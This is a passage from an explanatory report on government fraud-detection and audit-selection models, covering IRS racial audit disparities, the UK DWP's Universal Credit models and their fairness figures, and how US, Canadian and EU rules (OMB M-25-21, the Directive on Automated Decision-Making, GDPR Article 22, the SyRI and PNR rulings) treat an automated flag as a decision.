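The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers for their race, so its software can't use it and its staff can't easily check whether audit rates differ by race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith, Thomas Hertz and colleagues used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They did this for about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014.

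Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range is wide because they had to infer race. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low earners that the IRS mostly audits by post.

The researchers tested whether differences in underpaid tax could explain the higher audit rates. They simulated different ways of selecting cases, using data from audits that the IRS conducts on randomly chosen returns for research. If the IRS had picked the returns with the most underreported tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. The rate for Black taxpayers tended to rise when the simulated agency targeted wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, or when it tried to minimise the share of audits that found nothing.

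The share of audits that find nothing is 100 per cent minus the precision, so the last result shows that a sensible effort to raise precision can widen the gap between groups. One likely reason is that small mistakes on credit claims are common and easier to predict than the large sums that business owners hide. Much of the inequality came from the choice of what the model should look for, before anyone chose a threshold.

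In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and change how it selected these cases.

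### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more about group differences than most agencies, though only after some pressure. DWP pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can request an advance. Since before 2024, a machine learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk, and staff review the high-scoring requests.

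At first DWP reported only that its fairness analysis had raised no "immediate concerns". Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had withheld the results. The charity later obtained an internal analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and that the department agreed to publish its analysis.

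DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group's flag rate and precision with those of the largest group in the same category. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | Flag rate ratio | Precision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
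| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and was much less likely to be right when it did. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for the older groups and said it would retrain it. The ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over is much less reliable, because they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

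The model's precision was almost the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and DWP found no statistically significant difference. But the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. With equal precision, that means 2.27 times as many correct flags and 2.27 times as many wrong ones per request, so the two measures conflict. DWP does not publish the share of honest requests that were flagged, though it could estimate this from counts it already holds.

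DWP's test for a "good" result is too easy to pass, because it only requires a group's flag rate and precision (the share of flags that were right) to be both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. The model flagged couples 17 per cent less often than single claimants, and its precision for couples was 76 per cent lower, so DWP counts the result as good. But multiplying the two ratios (0.83 × 0.24) shows that staff confirmed fraud in couples' requests only a fifth as often, so a flag rate just 17 per cent lower was far too high. If half the flags on single claimants were right, the model would have wrongly flagged couples about 1.5 times as often as single claimants.

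DWP has some good answers. It notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request that appears to come from a young foreign national may have come from someone else. A high ratio therefore does not mean that real members of the group commit more fraud. DWP also mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests with the flagged ones and doesn't tell reviewers which are which, so a high score can't influence them. From this control sample, it estimates that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as random selection.

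DWP's measurements still have two weaknesses. DWP counts a flag as right if an employee then refuses the advance, so a mistaken refusal raises the model's measured precision. Age is also the only protected characteristic it tested. It couldn't compare people by race, sex or religion because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions, and its question about illness doesn't match the legal definition of disability.

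The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, looked into the nationality gap. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP showed the IMA classified information and satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA took no further action. Like the Dutch regulator's finding, this assurance is about the model's inputs, and a model that does not use nationality can still flag non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage, but outsiders cannot check this because DWP's published figures group all non-UK nationals together.

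### The 2026 trial and the 21 per cent figure

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists one machine learning model in use at DWP and four more in development and testing. DWP has since confirmed that it is testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, in which agents check whether people already receiving Universal Credit are getting the right amount. Sarah Healey, the department's top official, said the model helps staff prioritise cases and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performs badly, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

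DWP has been less forthcoming with figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

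The answer is worded narrowly and may be literally true while leaving out two models. DWP maintains that its claim reviews "are not fraud investigations", so the answer would not cover a model that selects claims for review. It arguably doesn't cover the advances model either, because that model sends requests to an employee who approves or declines them.

Critics of the trial often say that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes the figure to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* dates the Lab's report, *Millions Reviewed*, to September 2026, but the figure had already appeared in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The Lab probably took it from there.

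| Financial year | Reviews completed | Claims found incorrect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

The figure is sound, but it includes people whom DWP was underpaying. The share of reviews that found an overpayment was therefore lower, and some claimants gained from the check. The share also fell each year as the programme grew, perhaps because DWP had to look beyond the riskiest claims. The National Audit Office adds that the 20 per cent for 2024–25 was lower than DWP had expected.

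These reviews ended in March 2025, so the 21 per cent is better used as a benchmark for the model now on trial than as a measure of it. DWP would also need to review some claims at random, because 21 per cent is a good result only if far fewer claims are wrong overall, such as one in twenty rather than one in five. It should publish the results by group before it expands the trial. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that internal analyses of other pilot models at DWP also found disparities.

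### Does it help that staff make every decision?

DWP's main defence of both models is that they only select cases. A spokesperson told IBTimes UK that decisions on reviewed claims "will always be made by a DWP member of staff".

The department can fairly argue that the alternatives to AI searches also have drawbacks. Officers who choose cases by experience may be prejudiced, and they rarely record their reasons in a form that anyone can test. DWP says asking every claimant for full evidence before paying an advance would add steps for all of them. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a check, but it wastes many more checks on honest people.

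In the worked example, an agency that dropped its search and checked a random 10 per cent of claims would check 9,900 innocent people in each group and find only 100 wrong claims in each. The biased search flags 3,960 innocent people in group A and 7,920 in group B, and finds 800 wrong claims in each. Even group B, which the search treats worse, is better off than it would be under random checks on that scale. An unequal search may therefore be an improvement, and an agency should compare it with what it would do instead. This doesn't excuse an inequality that engineers could easily remove.

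The promise that staff make the final decision is a weaker defence, because it covers only the outcome of a review. Even if reviewers clear every innocent person, people in group B still go through 7,920 unnecessary reviews and people in group A through 3,960. Those reviews take time and cause worry that a correct decision can't undo. Whether reviewers correct a model's bias or add to it is a separate question.

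How much harm a wrong flag does depends on the check. For advances, most people wrongly flagged seem to have lost little. DWP reports that when staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had picked out. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, though, and people ask for advances because they need money quickly.

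People have to do much more in a Targeted Case Review. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish-language news report, gives the Lab's account that claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, often have to find documents from years earlier, and risk losing the benefit if they fail. Jed Meers of the Lab describes weeks of stress for people who mostly turn out to have received the right amount. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common bad experiences are, but about 736,000 reviews in 2024–25 found nothing wrong, so even a fairly uncommon problem would affect many people.

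If the new model selected non-UK nationals for these reviews at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, as the advances model did, the harm would be far greater than a one-day delay, even if every final decision were correct. DWP could reduce that harm without changing the model. The Lab has asked DWP to review no one more than once a year, to explain better why it is checking a claim, and to demand fewer documents at short notice.

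## Decide whether the flag counts as a decision: United States and Canada

DWP says that its models only select cases and that staff make the decisions. Agencies elsewhere make the same argument, which matters legally because many rules on government AI apply only where the software makes or shapes a decision. An agency has to work out whether those rules apply to the flag, to a decision that may follow weeks later, or to both. US and Canadian rules differ on this, but neither country exempts a search merely because a person makes the final decision.

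### The US test

The US test comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect". The effect may be on a person's civil rights, privacy or access to government services, among other things. The memorandum covers federal agencies and the AI that others develop or run for them, but not the state agencies that handle unemployment insurance and many other benefits.

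The definition covers "actions" as well as decisions, so an agency can't avoid it by arguing that opening an investigation isn't a decision. The output also only has to be *a* principal basis, so a score can qualify even if officials had another important reason.

Vought also lists purposes for which OMB presumes AI to be high-impact. Several describe the searches in question here:

- detecting fraudulent use, or attempted use, of government services
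- determining whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit
- deciding on penalties connected with government benefits
- producing risk assessments about individuals, identifying suspects or forecasting crime, in law enforcement
- assessing the risk of foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

A search for false benefit claims clearly belongs on this list. The IRS refund filter is a harder case because a tax refund is not obviously a "government service". But the filter's results are also used in criminal investigations, so it may count as law enforcement.

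The presumption applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, so an agency could argue that it must settle whether its AI does so before the presumption has any force. But Vought also requires an official to explain in writing why a use in a listed category does not meet the definition. That requirement makes more sense if the purpose of the search triggers the presumption and the agency then has to rebut it. An auditor should insist on this reading, because otherwise an agency could avoid the written explanation by deciding for itself that the AI is not a principal basis.

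Human oversight doesn't rebut the presumption by itself, because an agency can find a use high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". Oversight can still affect that finding indirectly, because an official who gathers new evidence may rely on that evidence and hardly at all on the score.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose a model ranks 1,000,000 benefit claims by risk and staff examine only the top 2 per cent, or 20,000 claims. They open the claim ranked 20,000th but not the one ranked 20,001st. No official had read either claim before the selection, so one claimant faces an investigation and the other doesn't only because of their scores. Staff numbers limit how many claims the agency examines, but the score is a principal basis for investigating this particular person, and probably the only one.

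The agency has a better argument that an investigation may have little effect on the claimant. If an employee compares the claim with wage records the agency already holds and closes the file ten minutes later, the claimant loses little beyond some privacy. But if staff demand months of bank statements within 14 days and suspend the benefit of anyone who doesn't reply, the check materially affects the claimant's access to the benefit even if it finds nothing wrong. The agency therefore has to consider what the check requires of people when it classifies the model.

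Now suppose the investigator obtains payroll records, finds that the claimant earned more than the limit for six months, hears their explanation and ends the benefit. Nobody would have opened the file without the score, but the score isn't a reason for the decision. The payroll records would justify the same decision if the case had begun with a neighbour's tip or if someone deleted the score from the file. The memorandum allows for this situation in a footnote, which states that AI can be part of a decision "pipeline" in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

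The footnote helps an agency much less when its file contains little besides the flag. If the claimant never answers the letter and the agency ends the benefit, the official reason is the failure to reply. But the score is still the only evidence that the claim was wrong, so the termination seems to rest on it. A score can also become a principal basis when the payroll records are ambiguous and the investigator treats the high ranking as the deciding factor.

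One qualifying decision or action is enough to make the model high-impact. An agency that ends benefits only on solid evidence would still have to follow OMB's practices if the model determines who faces a burdensome investigation. Vought doesn't define "principal basis", so an agency's lawyers could interpret it differently. A practical test for an auditor is whether the decision would stand without the score, but OMB has not adopted it.

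### Ways out of the US rules

An agency that thinks a listed use isn't high-impact can say so in a written determination. The official who makes the determination notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons. The Chief AI Officer must give the determination to OMB on request and can reverse it at any time. If a determination for the ranking model discussed only the terminations, that would be a warning sign, because the investigations are the stronger reason to treat the model as high-impact.

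Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Vought sets no maximum for either. The agency must also let people opt in and out "when possible" and apply the practices where practicable. Opting out is unlikely to be possible in a fraud search, because the people committing fraud would be the most likely to do it. A trial as small as Amsterdam's would presumably count as limited, but its subjects are real applicants who can be wrongly investigated.

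The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must tell OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver, but it still judges for itself what counts as an unacceptable impediment.

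The memorandum doesn't apply to AI used as part of a national security system, which other policies govern. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact rules for their other systems. Searches for terrorists, in which nearly every flag is likely to be false, are therefore among the most likely to fall outside these requirements.

The definition of AI also excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". As TTB describes them, the hand-written business rules on its dashboard would fall outside the memorandum. The memorandum would still cover a simple statistical model, because Vought specifies that no system is too simple to count as AI.

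The resulting line can separate two searches that do the same thing. Suppose an analyst writes a rule to flag every return that claims charitable gifts above 10 per cent of income, and software learns the same limit from past cases. Both searches flag the same people and make the same mistakes, but only the second counts as AI. Agencies can reasonably say that written rules are easier for people to read and correct, though this is much less true of several hundred interacting rules than of a single one.

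### What agencies must do for high-impact AI

Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document seven minimum practices for their high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must find another way to test, such as querying the system and observing its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and compares the expected benefit with existing processes. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
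3. Monitor the system for poor performance, harmful effects and changes in how staff use it.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret and act on its output.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and take account of what they say.

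An agency that doesn't comply must safely stop using the AI. The strength of this sanction depends on how much the practices require, and the fifth practice is especially vague.

The memorandum sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't specify what evidence reviewers must see, whether they must be able to reject a flag, or whether the agency must count how often they do. An office where an employee spends 30 seconds on each flagged claim, sees only the score and almost always confirms it could describe its oversight as "suitable". So could an office where an employee obtains wage records, reads the claimant's explanation and can reject the flag. The memorandum's one example, a safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm and can't practicably wait for human approval, offers little guidance on stopping someone's benefit.

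Vought also sets no maximum rate of false flags and no fixed interval for monitoring. Avoiding uniform figures is reasonable because the same memorandum governs medical devices, traffic control and benefit claims. But an agency free to choose its own standard should write it down before launch, so that an auditor has something definite to compare the agency's practice with. For the ranking model, the agency could state in the impact assessment which records a reviewer must check and who may overrule the score.

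### The 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memorandum that the Biden administration issued in 2024. Clara Langevin (2026) compared the two in *Who Governs Government AI?* for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which Vought merged into one. For rights-impacting AI, the test was already whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision or action, so the difficulty with the ranking model is older than the current wording.

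The safeguards changed more than the test did. According to Langevin, the 2024 memorandum required agencies to give public notice of their AI in plain language, notify affected individuals, mitigate discrimination and maintain ways to opt out. The 2025 practices don't include an equivalent duty to give notice or a general opt-out, and they rely more on appeals. Agencies must still assess the risk of unlawful discrimination. Langevin also says the exemption for pilots is new.

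For a fraud search, the missing opt-out probably matters little, since few agencies would let people decline fraud checks. The missing notice is more serious, because someone who doesn't know that a model flagged their claim can still appeal the loss of the benefit but has no reason to ask whether the model was working properly.

M-25-21 was still the governing policy when Langevin wrote in March 2026. She warned that agencies would apply it unevenly because each designs its own procedures and small agencies have fewer people who can assess an AI system. Two agencies could therefore buy the same ranking model and classify it differently.

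### Canada's wider test

In Canada, the argument about principal bases mostly does not arise. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses software to make an administrative decision or to help an official make one. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Directive covers a system at whatever stage it contributes, even if an officer makes the final decision.

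Fraud searches are almost certainly covered, because the guide's examples include estimating the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent and generating a score about a client. The Government of Canada also counts "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" as an administrative decision, so a department that used the ranking model would be covered when it opened an investigation. It would probably also be covered when it ended a benefit, even if payroll records fully justified that decision, because the model had contributed to an earlier decision in the series.

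The two governments also treat the borderline systems differently:

| Type of search | United States, M-25-21 | Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written entirely by people | Outside | Inside if they replace or assist judgment; outside if they only apply clear legal criteria |
| Pilot that affects real people | Exempt from the minimum practices if it meets the conditions | Inside |
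| National security system | Outside | Outside, though departments should comply as far as security allows |
| System that predates the rules | Inside | Outside if it dates from before April 2020 and has had no significant modification |
| Search by the national tax agency | Inside if high-impact | Outside |

The law that created the Canada Revenue Agency places it outside the directive, which is a large gap. A Canadian counterpart of the IRS refund filter would not be covered, however much it affected taxpayers. Departments that are covered can request exceptions from a central review board, with approval from the senior official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer.

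### How Canada grades a system

Once a system is covered, the department has to grade it. It answers a questionnaire of 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. Nearly two-thirds of those points depend on the effects of the decision and on the data the system uses. The department's percentage of the maximum score determines the level:

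| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score, which can lower the model's level. Suppose the ranking model scores 90 points for risk, which is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45 per cent of the maximum and puts the model at Level II.

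The Government of Canada requires more human involvement in decisions and more demanding peer review at higher levels. Under the directive's original 2019 text, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, while a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the government has since amended the directive three times, most recently on June 24, 2025, to strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

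If the levels are divided in a way similar to the 2019 text, the ranking model's drop to Level II would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. Good mitigation, which can include audit trails, data quality checks and a process for challenging decisions, may justify a lower level. But none of these measures ensures that anyone looks at a particular claimant's evidence before the benefit stops. A department that qualifies for the deduction should therefore check which human safeguard it would lose.

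Another weakness of the questionnaire is that it can understate risks a department hasn't investigated. The Government of Canada tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that hasn't found out how its search affects disabled claimants could receive a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found a problem.

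Outside scrutiny may catch some of these errors. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review for every system at Level II or above, and departments must publish their completed assessments. Even so, grading resolves only part of what the US memorandum leaves unresolved. Auditors can check compliance with a rule that a person must make the final decision, but an official who approves every flag in 30 seconds would satisfy it.

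### What an affected person can enforce

Vought states that the US memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If an agency skips the impact assessment for its ranking model, a claimant can't sue under the memorandum to force the agency to complete one. Enforcement is mostly internal. OMB can ask for the agency's records, and the Chief AI Officer can reclassify the system.

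A claimant who loses a benefit has to rely on other law, such as the benefit programme's own appeal process, constitutional due process or, for some comparisons between agencies' databases, the computer matching law. The memorandum can still help them find evidence, because it requires most agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, as well as summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact. These documents could show that the agency uses a model or has dropped a safeguard.

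Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canadian departments must provide whatever recourse is available against a decision at every impact level. But the directive is a government policy addressed to departments, and the Secretariat manages it and oversees their compliance. Someone who wanted a court to overturn a decision would probably have to argue that it was unreasonable or unfair under ordinary administrative law, and cite the department's breach of the directive as supporting evidence. They could at least start from the final assessment, a detailed document that departments must publish before they put a system into use.

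People whom investigators clear are in a weaker position. In the US, a claimant who spends six weeks finding old bank statements and keeps the benefit may have no adverse decision to appeal. A Canadian claimant has a somewhat better argument, because the government counts starting an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The claimant therefore has grounds to ask the department what recourse it offers against the investigation itself.

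## Decide whether the flag counts as a decision: European Union and United Kingdom

The US memorandum and the Canadian directive are instructions from a government to its own agencies. In the European Union, the main restriction is in a law that people can enforce in court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, limits decisions made by software alone. An agency that searches its records has to work out whether a flag counts as such a decision, and EU judges have interpreted "decision" broadly.

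### What Article 22 restricts

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about credit scores, the EU's highest court divided Article 22 into three conditions. The restriction applies only if all of them hold:

- **There is a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so it covers more than formal rulings.
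- **The decision is based solely on automated processing.** This includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data, for example to predict their reliability or behaviour.
- **It has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree.** Ending a benefit has a legal effect. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

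A fraud score for a benefit claimant is almost certainly profiling. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency must comply even if no one invokes it.

Article 22 has three exceptions: an organisation may take a fully automated decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Benefit agencies rarely have contracts with claimants, and someone who needs the money can hardly refuse consent, so in practice an agency needs an authorising law. The preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law, so Article 22 doesn't rule out automatic action against suspected fraud.

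A law that authorises automatic decisions, such as benefit cuts, must also protect the people affected. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards only for the contract and consent exceptions: a person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Court held that an authorising law must provide at least the same safeguards. The law must also require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors, and measures against discriminatory effects. The GDPR's general rules still apply, including the rule that an agency may use only accurate data that it needs.

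Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion, need either explicit consent or a proportionate law that serves a substantial public interest. This rule matters for disability benefits because almost every file contains health data.

The GDPR does not cover police work. A parallel EU law of 2016, the Law Enforcement Directive, requires each country to prohibit fully automated decisions that harm a person legally or affect them significantly, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. The directive has no exception for contracts or consent, and it bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. An agency whose search serves two purposes may have to follow both laws. A European version of the IRS refund filter would fall under the GDPR when it delayed a refund, and probably under the directive once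 criminal investigators used its results.

### When a score is already a decision

The credit case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information company. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. DWP defends its fraud models with a similar argument.

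The Court rejected the argument. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. If the recipient "draws strongly" on a score in this way, creating the score is an automated decision, even though someone else sends the refusal. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

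Much of the reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its method and the bank generally doesn't know it.

A fraud flag can meet the same test, depending on what officials do with it. Take the agency with 1,000,000 claims whose search produces 57,500 flags, of which 8,000 are right. Three ways of using the flags lead to different results:

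| What happens after a flag | Is the flag a decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|
| Software stops the benefit at once | Yes. Nobody else takes part. |
| An employee sees the score and stops the benefit in 95 per cent of flagged cases | Very probably. The employee draws strongly on the flag. |
| An employee obtains wage records, hears the claimant, and stops the benefit in 14 per cent of flagged cases | Probably not, as far as stopping the benefit is concerned. |

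In the second row, the agency would stop 54,625 benefits, at least 46,625 of them wrongly. Employees who confirm that many wrong flags can't be checking the software's results. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this on its own, because careful employees would also confirm 95 per cent of flags if 95 per cent were right. An auditor should compare the rate of agreement with the search's precision and look in the files for evidence other than the flag.

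The judgment leaves open whether a score counts as a decision when the same government agency calculates it and acts on it. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and its concern about missing explanations is weaker when one agency has the information and can provide it. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, and it would be odd if an agency could escape Article 22 by moving the scoring in-house. The reasoning fits best where a separate body or contractor sends flags to an agency.

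The other open question is whether selecting someone for investigation affects them enough for the flag to count as a decision. In the third row, the flag determines who is checked in every case, however careful the employee is afterwards. As under the US test, much depends on what the claimant has to do for the check. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on this question, but a Dutch court came close to doing so in a welfare fraud case.

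### The Dutch risk reports

Dutch government bodies used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to search their combined records for possible benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the process. Participating bodies, such as municipalities and the tax authority, agreed on a risk model with the social affairs ministry and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with the model. It then restored the identities of the people who matched and sent their details to the ministry, which analysed them further before notifying the participating bodies.

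The government kept the model and the algorithm secret, even from the judges. It published only a few examples of indicators. One was a sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year, which might mean hidden assets but might equally mean an inheritance.

Six organisations, including a trade union and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague found that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

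The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but objected to how the legislation allowed this. The law permitted the use of 17 broad categories of data and didn't say which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. Nobody had to tell people that the system had processed their data or reported them. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on low income or an immigrant background, since the state had used it only in poor neighbourhoods. Without knowing the model, the judges couldn't check whether the state had controlled that risk.

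On Article 22, the court held that submitting a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the person, even though officials still had to investigate. This is the best authority for treating a flag as harmful before anyone acts on it, but it is limited because the court expressly declined to decide whether SyRI met the full definition of automated decision-making. The court did not need to decide that because it could settle the case under Article 8.

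Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the SyRI ruling has little direct effect on other systems. (Zuiderveen Borgesius sits on the editorial board of the Dutch jurists' section's journal.) The ruling depended heavily on the government's secrecy about SyRI, and a court might accept a similar system if the government explained it better. The ruling is therefore stronger evidence that a state can't defend a search it refuses to describe than that pattern searches are unlawful. The government didn't appeal and stopped using SyRI, which seems never to have found much fraud.

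### Air passengers and the review of every match

The Court of Justice of the European Union has dealt in most detail with a search for which the law already required human review. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with databases and set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the court ruled on the challenge in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19.

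The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, partly because the searches were so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the software's matches found that at least five in six of the people it identified had been matched incorrectly. That is a precision of at most 17 per cent, close to the 13.9 per cent of the invented benefit search. The figure combines database lookups with matches against criteria, so it doesn't show how well the pattern searches did on their own.

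The judges thought the system still had some use despite its high error rate, since it had found some people who posed a risk. They held that its suitability "essentially depends" on people properly verifying the results. An agency that cut back this review would therefore weaken its legal grounds for running an inaccurate search.

#### Criteria that people set in advance

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, the reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

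The scope of the judgment is disputed. It clearly prohibits a model that adjusts its own weights every night and clearly allows an analyst's list of written criteria. Most government models are somewhere between the two, because engineers train them on past cases, fix the weights, and put them into use after someone approves them. The Court's wording targets changes made without human review, so it would seem to allow these models. But *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, interprets the judgment as targeting the use of self-learning algorithms to *develop* the criteria, which would prohibit many more systems.

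The Court's concern about opacity suggests that they can sensibly be separated by whether a reviewer can see what produced the score. In the logistic regression described earlier, a reviewer can see that a new bank account added 2.5 to the sum and can ask whether that makes sense for this person. With a large neural network, the reviewer may have only the score. Freezing the neural network makes it stable but no easier to review.

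The Court also set conditions for the content of the criteria:

- They must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect, on the basis of how those people book and travel.
- They must not use race, religion, health and similar characteristics, and they must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage even if the wording is neutral.
- They must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as facts that point towards guilt.
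- The unit must review them regularly and use its experience to reduce the number of false matches.

The requirement to include innocent explanations is unusual and would improve many fraud searches. For example, the anomaly search for large charitable gifts could check whether the taxpayer had recently inherited money. This would remove some false flags before anyone reviewed them.

#### What the reviewer has to do

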